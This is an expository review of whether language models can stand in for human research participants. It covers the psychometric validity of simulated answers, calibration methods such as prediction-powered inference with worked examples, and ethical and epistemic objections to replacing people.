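Early studies found that language models failed at the lowest level. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured how much models agreed with both of two opposite statements, such as being extraverted and being introverted. On their scale, people averaged close to 0, and a respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. The team then had each model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 100 different personas, and the items did not form the five groups in any of the three models.

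Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, showed how average scores can hide this. They compared about 400 sets of answers from each of three OpenAI models with those of 365 British people. GPT-4's average scores looked sensible, and its scores for honesty and humility fell as its scores for dark traits such as psychopathy rose, as theory predicts. But its answers had no interpretable factor structure. One factor consisted almost entirely of negatively worded items, which suggests that wording shaped the answers more than personality did.

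The prompts in that study did not describe different people, so the answers varied only through random sampling. This makes the result more relevant to whether GPT-4 has a personality than to whether it can simulate a population. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) studied the personality question in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, using 50 models and 45 questionnaires. One dimension accounted for 47 percent of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. It was related to how readily models endorsed statements about inner experience and to how socially desirable the statements were, and it spanned the traits the questionnaires were designed to measure.

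Results from studies of simulated people are more mixed. In each of four studies, Cipriani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer as about 300 British people described only by age, gender and ethnicity. The simulated data reproduced the intended factors in three of the four, and configural and metric invariance held consistently. In two studies, the researchers built a new questionnaire from simulated answers before giving it to people, so the model could not have seen the human results. These two studies also reached scalar invariance. The spread of simulated scores still differed markedly from the spread of human scores, and the researchers recommend the method only for early drafts of a questionnaire.

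Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested newer models against 263 Lithuanian employees and found that the outcome depended on the questionnaire. They used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the human loadings *a* with the simulated loadings *b* on a matching factor:

φ = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

A value of 1 means the loadings follow the same pattern. Unrelated loadings can also produce high values, so the team shuffled the items 500 times to see how high the values would be by chance.

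| Questionnaire | Average congruence | Expected by chance | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 with a usable solution |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |

Work engagement had the highest congruence but was much closer to chance than work performance, so a high coefficient means little unless it is compared with chance. The models also blurred related constructs. By a standard criterion, 67 percent of subscale pairs were too alike to count as separate constructs, compared with 33 percent in the human data.

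Giving a model more information about each person helps, but not enough to make its measurements equivalent to those from people. Zhang and Ma gave four models detailed records of real people and compared the personality answers of the resulting simulated "twins" with those people's own. One model, Gemma 4, reproduced the five groups of items regardless of how much information it received. But in the main dataset no model reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings for people and twins. People and their twins could therefore have similar openness scores even though different items contributed to them.

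Training on human answers helps too. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, put personality scores into the prompt of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and got a congruence of at most 0.50 on 20 test items. They then trained a small set of added weights on 15,775 people's answers to 30 other items, and congruence rose to about 0.85. Congruence between two halves of the human sample was 0.99. A simple network trained on the same data without a language model reached only 0.40, so what Qwen had learned from text helped it apply the traits to new items.

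Their next test was closer to Cronbach and Meehl's network. The trained proxies answered questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, and the team compared the correlations with those in published research. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 on average. But a crude rule that assumes good qualities go together, and needs no model, scored 0.82. The proxies may have learned little more about these four constructs than which ones people admire.

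Even a full match in structure would be weak evidence that a model shares human concepts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also generated answers with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how often people give each answer and how the answers correlate. When fitted to other employees' answers, the formula scored 0.82 on their overall measure of similarity to the human data, about the same as the best language model (0.81), even though it has no concept of work or engagement.

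Factor analysis also describes differences between people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that such models do not by themselves support conclusions about what causes one individual's answers. Invariance tests are therefore better suited to ruling proxies out than to validating them. If a silicon sample fails at the configural level, its scale scores combine items that do not belong together, and comparing them with human scores makes little sense.

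### People with different concepts also take part

One objection is that researchers do not require human participants to share a concept either. Some people judge an act mostly by its outcome, and a researcher studying blame would keep their ratings. It seems inconsistent to reject a language model that follows the same rule.

A human participant belongs to the population under study, so an unusual rating is part of the result. A proxy's rating is an estimate of what other people would say, so a rating that ignores intent is wrong if those people care about intent. The objection does succeed against one version of the argument, because there may be no single human concept of blame for a model to share. What a proxy must reproduce depends on whom it represents, and for a population this includes the differences between people as well as what they have in common.

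Human data also fall short of the standard that critics apply to proxies. The expected personality structure fitted the responses of Peereboom and colleagues' British participants only moderately well, and in one of Zhang and Ma's two human datasets the items did not separate cleanly into the five traits. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice and that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

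This makes it unfair to dismiss proxies for failing a test that was never applied to many human studies. But it also gives little reason to trust them, because if nobody knows what a questionnaire measures in people, nobody knows what a model has matched when it reproduces their answers.

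## The view that human data and statistical correction can replace the match

Researchers who judge a proxy by its answers and those who judge it by its concepts both count on it to resemble people on questions that people haven't yet been asked. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that resemblance in one setting never guarantees resemblance in the next. They recommend calibration, which uses the gap between human and simulated answers to the same question to correct the estimate. This works however the model produces its answers, so the model doesn't need to have matched people in the past or to share their concepts.

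### Why a match in one study does not carry over

Hullman and colleagues criticise an approach called validate-then-simulate, in which a researcher shows that a model's answers agree with human answers in one study, then uses the model alone in a related one. Researchers accept many kinds of agreement as sufficient, including effects in the same direction, correlated effect sizes and readers' failure to tell simulated answers from real ones. Some extend the result only to the same game with more rounds, while others extend it to populations or historical periods from which nobody can collect data. Hullman and colleagues think the approach can help researchers explore ideas, but they reject it for confirming hypotheses because it comes with no stated conditions under which the agreement will continue.

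A recent test shows how a close match can mislead. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. They fine-tuned four models on a pilot sample of about a fifth of each trial and compared the models' predictions with the behaviour of a larger held-out group. Most of the predicted vaccination rates were within sampling error of the real ones.

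But the trials were meant to measure how much each intervention changed those rates, and the models' estimates of these changes largely reproduced the pilot's results, including those due to chance. A payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in the held-back Swedish group. The models trained only on the pilot estimated an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, and the pilot's raw figure was 1.6. Across the five Swedish interventions, these models did no better than a forecast of zero effect for every intervention.

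### Two conditions for using uncorrected answers

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) identify the conditions under which researchers can use a model's answers without correcting them. They write mainly for economists who use language models to label texts, but also apply the analysis to simulated participants. They treat the model as a black box, so their conditions do not depend on how any particular model works.

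The first condition is no training leakage. With leakage, a model's score on published experiments overstates how well it will do on new ones. Telling the model to ignore what it has seen does not solve the problem. Given the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in Congress, GPT-4o completed 344 word for word, and it still completed 330 when told to disregard anything later than the bill's introduction. Researchers can rule out leakage by using a model whose weights were fixed and published before the study materials were written.

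Another solution is to define a finite set of scenarios, such as every version of a game that varies in stakes and number of players, and choose at random which ones to run with people. Hullman and colleagues point out that the model's accuracy on this random sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if it has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate applies only to that set.

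The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged. If researchers want an average, the errors must cancel out across everyone. If they want a difference between two groups, the errors must have the same average in both. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with a regression of donations on political affiliation:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*Z* + η

Here *Y* is a person's donation, *Z* is 1 for supporters of one party and 0 for supporters of the other, and η is everything else that affects the donation. The coefficient β₁ is the gap between the two groups' average donations. If the model's answer for each person is *Y* + ε, where ε is its error, a regression on the model's answers gives

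β₁ + (average ε when *Z* = 1) − (average ε when *Z* = 0)

Suppose two groups of the same size actually give $20 and $22 on average. The model's estimate is $1 too low for the first group and $1 too high for the second. These errors are only about 5 percent of a typical donation, and they cancel in the overall average, which is still $21. But the estimated gap between the groups is $4, twice the true gap. Simulating more people would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Errors of this kind are likely whenever a model exaggerates what its training text associates with a group.

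Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model with small errors can still cause such bias. Only a model that reproduces the human measurement everywhere is safe for every analysis. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who could be confident of having such a model would no longer need the simulation.

In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study in which an automatic method labels documents, for example as hate speech or not, and researchers then use the labels in a regression. The regression estimates were badly biased even though 90 percent of the labels were correct. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, which should miss the true value 5 percent of the time, missed it 60 percent of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias in these simulations at roughly 30 percent. The exact figures depend on how the data were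 simulated, and a different pattern of labeling errors could make the results better or worse. Still, few proxies predict individual survey answers with close to 90 percent accuracy.

### How the correction works

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the most widely used correction, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Suppose that a pollster asks 200 people whether they support a policy, and 52 percent say yes. A model given the profiles of the same 200 people predicts 60 percent. Given the profiles of 10,000 other people from the same population, it predicts 61 percent. The corrected estimate is the model's average on the large sample plus the gap between people and model on the shared sample:

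0.61 + (0.52 − 0.60) = 0.53

The estimate is right on average because both sets of profiles come from the same population, so the model's two averages have the same expected value and cancel out, leaving the human average. If the model were 30 points more favourable to the policy throughout, the estimate would be 0.91 + (0.52 − 0.90), which is also 0.53.

Rearranging the sum as 0.52 + (0.61 − 0.60) shows what the simulated answers contribute. The model predicts slightly less support among the 200 participants than in the larger sample, which suggests that the pollster happened to recruit slightly too many opponents. The estimate moves up by one point to compensate. How much to trust this adjustment depends on how well the model predicts who supports the policy, so a later version of the method multiplies it by a weight λ:

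estimate = human average + λ × (model average on the large sample − model average on the shared sample)

With λ = 0, the pollster ignores the model. With λ = 1, the result is the 0.53 above. To find the best weight, let *n* be the number of people who answered, *N* the number of additional profiles, σ²ₕ and σ²ₘ the variances of the human and model answers, and ρ the correlation between them across people. The variance of the estimate is

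σ²ₕ/*n* − 2λρσₕσₘ/*n* + λ²σ²ₘ(1/*n* + 1/*N*)

This is smallest when λ = ρ(σₕ/σₘ) × *N*/(*N* + *n*), which gives

(σ²ₕ/*n*) × (1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*))

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone, and the second is the reduction due to the model. To get the same precision using only human answers, a pollster would need *n* / (1 − ρ²*N*/(*N* + *n*)) people, which is called the effective sample size.

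A badly chosen weight can make the estimate worse than using the human answers alone. If a pollster fixed λ at 1 when the correlation was only 0.2, the estimate from 200 people plus the simulation would be about as precise as one from 123 people alone, assuming that model and human answers varied equally. If the weight is chosen well, a useless model gets a weight near zero and the pollster is left with the human average.

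Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues developed for labelling texts, reaches a similar result from the other direction. It starts with a prediction for every case and adds a correction for the cases that experts have also labelled:

corrected value = prediction + (*R*/π) × (expert label − prediction)

*R* is 1 if an expert labelled the case and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that case for labelling. If experts label 100 documents out of 10,000 at random, π is 0.01, so each error they find counts 100 times to represent errors in the documents they did not label. For an average estimated from a simple random sample, this is the same as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1. The method also allows unequal sampling, such as sampling a small minority at a higher rate, as long as the researcher knows each probability and none is zero.

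Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to experiments on people. They treat human answers as the gold standard and the model's as "potentially informative observations". Their method helps a researcher with a fixed budget decide how many people to recruit and how many to simulate. Van Loon and Kanopka released software for such studies, described in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026).

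*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) objects that treating predictions as additional subjects changes the question, because the result describes a mixture of human and synthetic participants. This objection does not seem to apply to the polling example, where the model's averages cancel out and the estimate still concerns people. It would matter if the additional profiles described a different kind of person from those recruited. The paper proposes a method that avoids the problem because it adds no simulated participants. Researchers predict each real participant's outcome before the experiment and include the prediction in an ordinary regression, as they would include age.

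### What the correction buys

For a sample of 200 people, the gain depends far more on the correlation than on the number of simulated answers:

| Correlation between model and human answers | Effective sample with 10,000 additional profiles | Effective sample with unlimited profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 265 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 537 | 556 |

If a human answer costs $3, the 65 people gained at a correlation of 0.5 are worth $195. The pollster needs 10,200 model answers for that gain, so the simulation saves money only if each model answer costs less than about 2 cents. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is about a quarter of a cent.

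Gains in real studies have been small, closer to the top of the table than to the bottom. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones and got an effective sample of at most 11,275. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce that result. Stefan Krsteski's team used 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14 percent.

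Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial gave similar results. The best model added the equivalent of about 250 participants to a sample of 1,657, a gain of 15 percent. In Ghana, no model produced a gain distinguishable from zero. Whether people there got vaccinated depended largely on their village, and the participants' demographic profiles did not indicate which villages had high uptake.

The Swedish results also show that errors in a model's estimate of the average matter little once researchers apply the correction. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's estimates of the vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but they still added 6 to 11 percent to the effective sample size because the model gave higher probabilities to people who were more likely to get vaccinated. The average gain from the models trained on the pilot fell from 10 percent to 2 when the team replaced each probability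 with a simulated yes or no drawn from it. A silicon sample in the usual sense, made up of simulated respondents who each give one answer, may therefore be a poor way to use a model's predictions.

Even digital twins, which draw on a lot of information about each person, could add little precision in the 12 experiments examined in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-4.1-mini twins, using the public dataset that also supplied the gratitude study's twins. A twin adds precision to an experiment only if it predicts who will answer above or below the average for their own group. The median within-group correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which would add at most as much precision as enlarging the sample by about 7 percent. Replacing even a tenth of a planned sample would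 require a correlation above 0.31, however many twins the researchers used.

One reason for such modest gains is that people are hard to predict. Jessica Hullman explains in her blog post *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) that the noise ceiling in psychology is low. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and their view on one political issue may be little help in predicting their view on another. Better models will not remove this limit. The limit is less severe when language models label texts, because trained readers mostly agree about what a text means. Ludwig and colleagues had human labels for 250 bills and model labels for 5,000. In their simulations, combining the two sets of labels always gave a more accurate estimate on average than using the 250 human labels alone.

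The results also depend on what is being predicted. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) found that basic demographic information generally predicts people's health better than it predicts their political and social attitudes. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a gain in precision equivalent to almost 50 percent more data, but the model was using a scientific paper's abstract to predict how often other researchers would cite it, which is a different task from predicting how a person will answer.

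Even a real gain may not require a language model. In Sweden, a simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well as the best language model. The regression needed human data, but so does calibration. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* found that language models have the largest advantage over methods trained on very few human answers, and that those methods improve with more answers. Better study design can also help more than either. The researchers estimated that in Ghana, spreading the same number of participants across all the villages instead of concentrating them in 45 would have helped as much as recruiting 2.7 times as many people.

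### Shared concepts and precision

If calibration works, concept alignment affects an estimate's precision but not its validity. Suppose researchers use the proxy that judges blame only by damage to estimate the average blame people assign across harmless acts, deliberate damage, accidents and failed attempts, all equally common. The human sample reveals the proxy's errors on accidents and failed attempts, and correcting for them gives the right average.

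Lacking the concept of intent still makes the proxy's ratings less useful. Across the four cases, they correlate with people's at 0.55, so combining 10,000 of them with 200 human ratings would give about as much precision as 286 human ratings alone. If the proxy followed the human rule exactly, the combination would be as precise as 10,200 human ratings. The example exaggerates the benefit of sharing the concept, since it assumes that everyone follows one rule without variation. But in an experiment that varies only intent, the proxy would add nothing, and calibration would recover the true effect entirely from the human ratings.

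In many studies, a model that shares the average person's concept would not improve precision either. If everyone rates the same accident, the model predicts a 4 for each person. A constant prediction does not correlate with people's ratings, so the effective sample stays at 200. To improve precision, the model would have to predict who will give a 6 and who will give a 2, which requires capturing how people differ in the weight they give to intent and damage.

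Wang and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch. In a framing experiment, which tests whether describing the same options differently changes people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in their twins. The effects were similar, but the correlation within groups was 0.003, so the twins would not have let the researchers recruit fewer people. The highest correlation came from an experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to care more about the share of lives saved than the number, but the twins' effect was in the opposite direction from people's. Wang and colleagues conclude that behavioural resemblance is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for reducing the amount of human data a study needs.

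Calibration can remove the need for human concepts only where researchers can collect human answers. The argument for shared concepts was mostly about conditions in which nobody has asked people yet, so there are no human answers to calibrate against.

### The limits of calibration

Researchers need new human data for each question. A correction for attitudes to nuclear power may not work for wind farms, since the model may err differently on the two. This removes much of the original appeal of proxies, which researchers hoped to use to study small minorities and elites who rarely answer surveys, people in the past, and questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. In most of these cases, they cannot get the human sample that calibration requires. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that asking more models does not solve this problem. It found simulations most reliable when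 researchers based them on human data from the same survey.

Applying a correction to a different population also assumes that the model makes the same errors there. Wang and colleagues tried this with a study of how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. They measured six models' errors on the original participants, then applied the corrections to predictions for people in the digital twin dataset. The original study found overestimates of 24 to 38 points. With 500 human answers, the corrected results for five models came within 7 points of these figures on average, but those for Llama 4 Scout were still 29 points away. Nobody had asked the second group these questions, so even the close results do not show that the correction worked for them.

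The human sample also has to be representative, because calibration moves the estimate towards what a larger sample of the same kind of people would show. If the 200 participants are all students, the result describes students, however varied the simulated profiles are. Researchers can reweight an unrepresentative sample if they know how it differs from the population, but this adds assumptions. Calibration also cannot repair a questionnaire that does not measure extraversion in people.

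A small human sample also makes correction difficult, because researchers must estimate the model's errors from it. The correction is right on average over many samples but can be wrong in any one of them. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that there is no universal minimum sample size, because the number of people needed depends on the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup is of interest. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the errors reliably might be just as happy using that data alone. They think calibration makes most sense where precision is valuable and people are expensive to recruit, as in some health research.

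When researchers cannot afford to test every idea on people, they can use a language model to choose which ones to test, an approach called simulate-then-validate. A psychologist might simulate 50 versions of a mindfulness exercise and test only the most promising on people. Laboratories could also simulate old experiments to decide which most need repeating.

Hullman and colleagues consider using simulations to choose studies less risky than replacing human participants with models, but they doubt that it will save much effort. Many psychological effects are small, and a slight bias in the model can hide them or create false ones. In one large replication project, models produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. A model like that would filter out few bad ideas. In another project, simulations correctly predicted the direction of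 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues want laboratories to report how they used simulations to choose their studies, along with the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust a model's ranking.

Finally, a corrected estimate does not explain how people reach their answers. With enough human answers, calibration would remove the false default effect that the twins showed for organ donation. But the correction is a single number that would be the same whether the twins had repeated a famous paper's finding or had misjudged how strongly people feel about their organs. It also would not explain why the human participants ignored the default.

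## The view that no degree of match justifies replacement

Calibration still depends on human answers. Some researchers go further and think that people must remain the main source of evidence about people, however well language models imitate them. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest hold that research on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought, as quoted in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*. Critics give several separate arguments for this conclusion, so answering one does not answer the others.

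Most of these critics accept proxies as an aid to research. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) reviewed the uses Dillion and colleagues had suggested, such as refining hypotheses and piloting questions, and pointed out that none of them replaces the participants in the main study. They had doubts even about piloting, because researchers pilot a question partly to see who misreads it, and a language model may understand wording that people misread.

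D'Alessandro and Thompson, in *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, report a more encouraging case. GPT-4 flagged three questionnaire items as flawed, and separate research had found problems with two of them. Full replacement of human participants still seemed rare when they were writing in late 2024. They knew of no mainstream psychology journal that had published findings about people based only on simulated data.

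### Simulated answers as evidence

Simulated answers are predictions rather than new observations of people. If half the public changed its mind tonight, a survey tomorrow would detect the change, but a simulation would not unless someone had first given the model new text.

Harding and colleagues ask what a researcher should conclude when a model with a good record of matching human answers gives a surprising answer to a moral question that nobody has yet put to people. People might give the same answer, but the model might also have responded to a detail of the prompt that people would ignore, or the question might be too unlike anything in the model's training text. The researcher has to ask people to find out which explanation is right.

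Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that most people would approve of a certain act, and a model that is right 80 percent of the time predicts that they would. By Bayes' rule, the chance that most people approve is now

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

When the model gives a surprising result, it is still more likely to be wrong than right. If it were right 95 percent of the time, the chance that the surprising result is correct would be 68 percent, so the argument weakens as models improve. But we cannot tell from the model's record on old questions how accurate it is on new ones. A surprising result from a human sample needs checking too, but it can be checked with new people, whereas a second run of the model is likely to repeat the error.

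Harding and colleagues accept using a model's answer to adjust one's expectations slightly. For example, if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, that is some reassurance that people would agree. Harding and colleagues add that many other sources can offer such reassurance without counting as experimental data.

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) calls a similar problem an epistemic dilemma. Researchers who want to generalise from a model to people must check its answers against human data, which defeats the purpose of replacing people. Those who ignore this and treat models as a primary source of evidence about the mind commit what Lin calls the "substitution fallacy". A separate mistake, "alignment as explanation", is to infer from matching answers that the model and people reach them in the same way.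 In one set of tests, adding "let's think step by step" to the instructions improved the reasoning of language models but not of people.

Lin also rejects the assumption that a model answers as the average person would, because developers build models to outperform people. Psychologists study human mistakes using puzzles designed to tempt people into a wrong answer, and GPT-4 did better than people on such puzzles. Improving a model can even make it match people less well. Before 2022, models that predicted the next word better also better matched how long people take to read a sentence. Since then, according to Nautilus, the more accurate models have matched reading times less well, probably because they do not share the limits of human working memory.

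Defenders of replacement can reply that a prediction can be trustworthy without being an observation. Astronomers predict eclipses from past records, and people trust those predictions before the eclipses happen. People's past answers also predict many of their later ones, which is how GPT-3 predicted which kinds of people would vote Republican in 2020.

This reply shows that old records can be good evidence only about things that stay stable. Opinions change far more than orbits do, and GPT-3 missed that year's national swing. Harding and colleagues give the example of American attitudes to LGBT issues, which shifted rapidly in the 2000s. Frequent retraining shortens the delay, but a model still can't reflect a change in opinion until people have written about it. Lin adds that if researchers relied on simulated answers instead of collecting human ones, they would keep recycling old attitudes,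 including old errors.

### Whether proxies would narrow psychology

Crockett and Messeri (2025) warn in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* that proxies could entrench narrow research practices while encouraging researchers to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. Supporters hope instead that proxies will let psychologists study more kinds of people, in more settings, than they can now.

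Online recruitment has already pushed psychologists towards tasks that people can do alone at a computer. Researchers judge language models as proxies by comparing them with human data from such tasks. A model that passes has matched what Crockett and Messeri call the "tamed laboratory subject", and may be a poor guide to how the same person behaves at work or in a quarrel.

A language scientist writing in Nautilus describes a graduate school project that tracked people's eye movements as they followed spoken instructions to handle real objects. The team had no idea whether the method would work. A language model would have been no help, because almost nothing was known about how speech guides the eyes.

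Replacing participants with a language model can hide which groups a study has missed. A researcher who prompts one model to answer as 200 people from 20 countries gets a dataset that looks diverse, even though the model may misrepresent many of those groups. Psychology's samples were already narrow before researchers used models, with participants drawn disproportionately from Western, educated and rich societies, and many of them students, but a researcher who tests 200 students knows who is missing.

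*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls Crockett and Messeri's critique "correct but incomplete". It argues that language models can widen psychology if researchers use them to make it easier to study diverse people, and check the results with human participants. This is a good answer for cross-cultural studies, where the main obstacle is cost. It is less convincing for historical populations, another of the paper's examples, because researchers can't check simulated responses with people who are no longer alive.

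D'Alessandro and Thompson describe a version of the worry that would remain even if silicon samples were statistically identical to human ones. Researchers short of time and money would favour questions that suit language models and might neglect kinds of thinking that have little to do with language. D'Alessandro and Thompson call this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. They acknowledge that every research tool has this effect, but think that scientists understand the blind spots of human researchers better and know more ways to correct for them.

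Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that money from technology companies pushes in the same direction by encouraging questions those companies like. These predictions about how researchers will respond to incentives could be wrong. For example, a laboratory that saves money on pilot studies could use it to reach people psychologists rarely study.

### What people bring to a study

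*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed or tested replacing participants with AI. Fourteen of the 16 mentioned speed as a benefit, eight mentioned cost, eight mentioned more diverse data and six mentioned protecting people from harm. The team chose prominent examples and followed their citations, so these counts may not represent the whole field.

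Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles, such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, from conflicts that they think better models could not remove. One of these conflicts is about power, and here they draw on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in 1969 that real participation in public planning gives power to people who lack it. Participants can refuse to answer, withdraw, complain or report an unethical study to the authorities. A model that replaces them does none of this on their behalf, so control passes from the participants to the researcher or developer.

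This argument is strongest when a study informs decisions that affect the people it represents, such as how a city builds housing or how an AI system should behave. It is weaker when paid volunteers spend ten minutes judging the length of lines and have no say in the research. Agnew and colleagues would answer that researchers ought to give such volunteers more power. They may be right, but that criticism applies to much existing research as well as to proxies.

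Their other conflict concerns how researchers understand what an answer means. Suppose a user chooses 2 on a seven-point scale comparing two website designs. The researcher takes this as a preference for the first design partly because they know what it is like to prefer something and can imagine being in the user's place. If an alien entered the laboratory, nudged the mouse and also registered a 2, the researcher would have no good reason to think that a preference caused it. Agnew and colleagues grant that language models are less foreign than the alien, since the models learn from human text, but think that researchers can imagine themselves in a model's place only to a very limited extent.

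Psychologists also study infants and people from cultures they know little about, so difficulty in trading places with participants cannot rule out research altogether. Agnew and colleagues accept that this difficulty comes in degrees and that researchers who share less experience with their participants have to question their assumptions more. The difficulty matters less to someone who only wants to predict which button users will press.

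This view matters most in interviews, where researchers try to learn how people make sense of their own lives. Hoda Heidari's team studied whether language models could take part in such research. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Can generative AI replace humans in qualitative research studies*, she says that people contribute nuances that models cannot, "no matter how good the technology is". But her team's findings are evidence only about the models it studied, so they cannot establish what every future model will lack.

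### Studies that could harm people

The best ethical case for replacement is that some research hurts its participants. Aher and colleagues suggested using simulations to study what to say to someone who is suicidal, which would be unethical to test on people at risk. They also simulated Milgram's study, so no one had to believe they were torturing a stranger. Other proposals would spare workers the unpleasant job of provoking AI systems into producing harmful content. Agnew and colleagues concede that their practical objections don't address the aim of protecting people, and that a researcher might think this protection worth the loss of accuracy.

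But wrong answers can harm people too. Matthew Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics calls simulating suicidal people "so incredibly risky" in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, which warns that false results could shape treatments and policies. The harm would then fall on patients who never agreed to take part in a study. These simulations are also the hardest to check, because the concerns that stop researchers from running the experiment on people also stop them from getting human results to compare it with.

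A limited use seems easier to defend. A clinical team could use simulations to reject wording that looks dangerous, then test the rest with volunteers under supervision. The simulations would add a safeguard, but the team would not rely on them to establish that the remaining wording is safe.

Replacement can be unfair even when nobody is in physical danger. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues recognise the ethical benefits in sensitive research but warn of epistemic injustice, which occurs when models systematically misrepresent certain groups in their role as sources of knowledge. Several proposals that Agnew's team reviewed would simulate women, racial minorities or vulnerable people to make data more diverse. Some of these people may be tired of taking part in research and happy to let a model take their place, but Agnew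 and colleagues think researchers should ask them first.

### Too detailed to explain anything

A scientific model is useful partly because it leaves things out. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that simulated people built from language models leave out too little. Their example is the Bass model, which Frank Bass introduced in 1969 to describe how a new product spreads:

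*f*(*t*) = [*p* + *qF*(*t*)] × [1 − *F*(*t*)]

*F*(*t*) is the share of people who have adopted the product by year *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the share who adopt in that year. The number *p* measures the influence of advertising and the media, and *q* measures the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, adoption is 1 percent of the population a year when nobody has the product and 4.25 percent a year when half the population has it. Doubling *q* would raise the 4.25 percent to 8 percent, so a researcher can calculate how much imitation matters.

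Zeng and colleagues then imagine rebuilding the model with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. Each step of the simulation represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so one conversation has to represent a year of changing attitudes. The agents might talk about something unrelated, such as the weather, so the researcher has to keep them on the subject and end the conversation after a few exchanges.

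The researcher could instead tell Stony to adopt the product once enough friends have it, but then the conversations would be unnecessary. Stony must also stay in character while changing his mind believably over decades. The simulation produces thousands of pages of dialogue and an adoption curve. If the curve rises too fast, the researcher has no *q* to lower and must rewrite prompts, personalities and memories by trial and error.

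The simulation is a thought experiment. Researchers can run some controlled tests on language models, as Horton and colleagues did by varying only the minimum wage. They could also fit *p* and *q* to the simulated curve, but the fitted numbers would summarise what the agents did without explaining why.

The objection applies mainly to explanation. Zeng and colleagues rate language-model agents as weak for explaining social patterns, mixed for predicting them, and strong for training and role play. A pollster estimating what share of voters support a policy does not need a simple model of how voters decide. Real participants are at least as complicated as Stony, but nobody expects them to be simple, because they are what the researcher wants to explain.

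### If a model shared human concepts perfectly

If a model organised and used its concepts exactly as people do, and reproduced the differences between people, part of the evidential argument would fail. A surprising answer from the model would no longer be likely to come from a detail that people ignore, and judgments that matched people's would be better evidence of matching reasoning.

Even if a model had human concepts, changing attitudes would remain a problem. Two people with the same concept of risk may rate nuclear power differently if only one of them has heard about a recent accident, so a model would need information about the accident as well as the concept. Researchers would also need human data to discover that the model was aligned with people and to notice if that changed.

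Lin doubts that a model could reproduce human behaviour in all circumstances, arguing that the problem is computationally intractable. But a problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions in particular cases, and most studies need only a few questions answered well.

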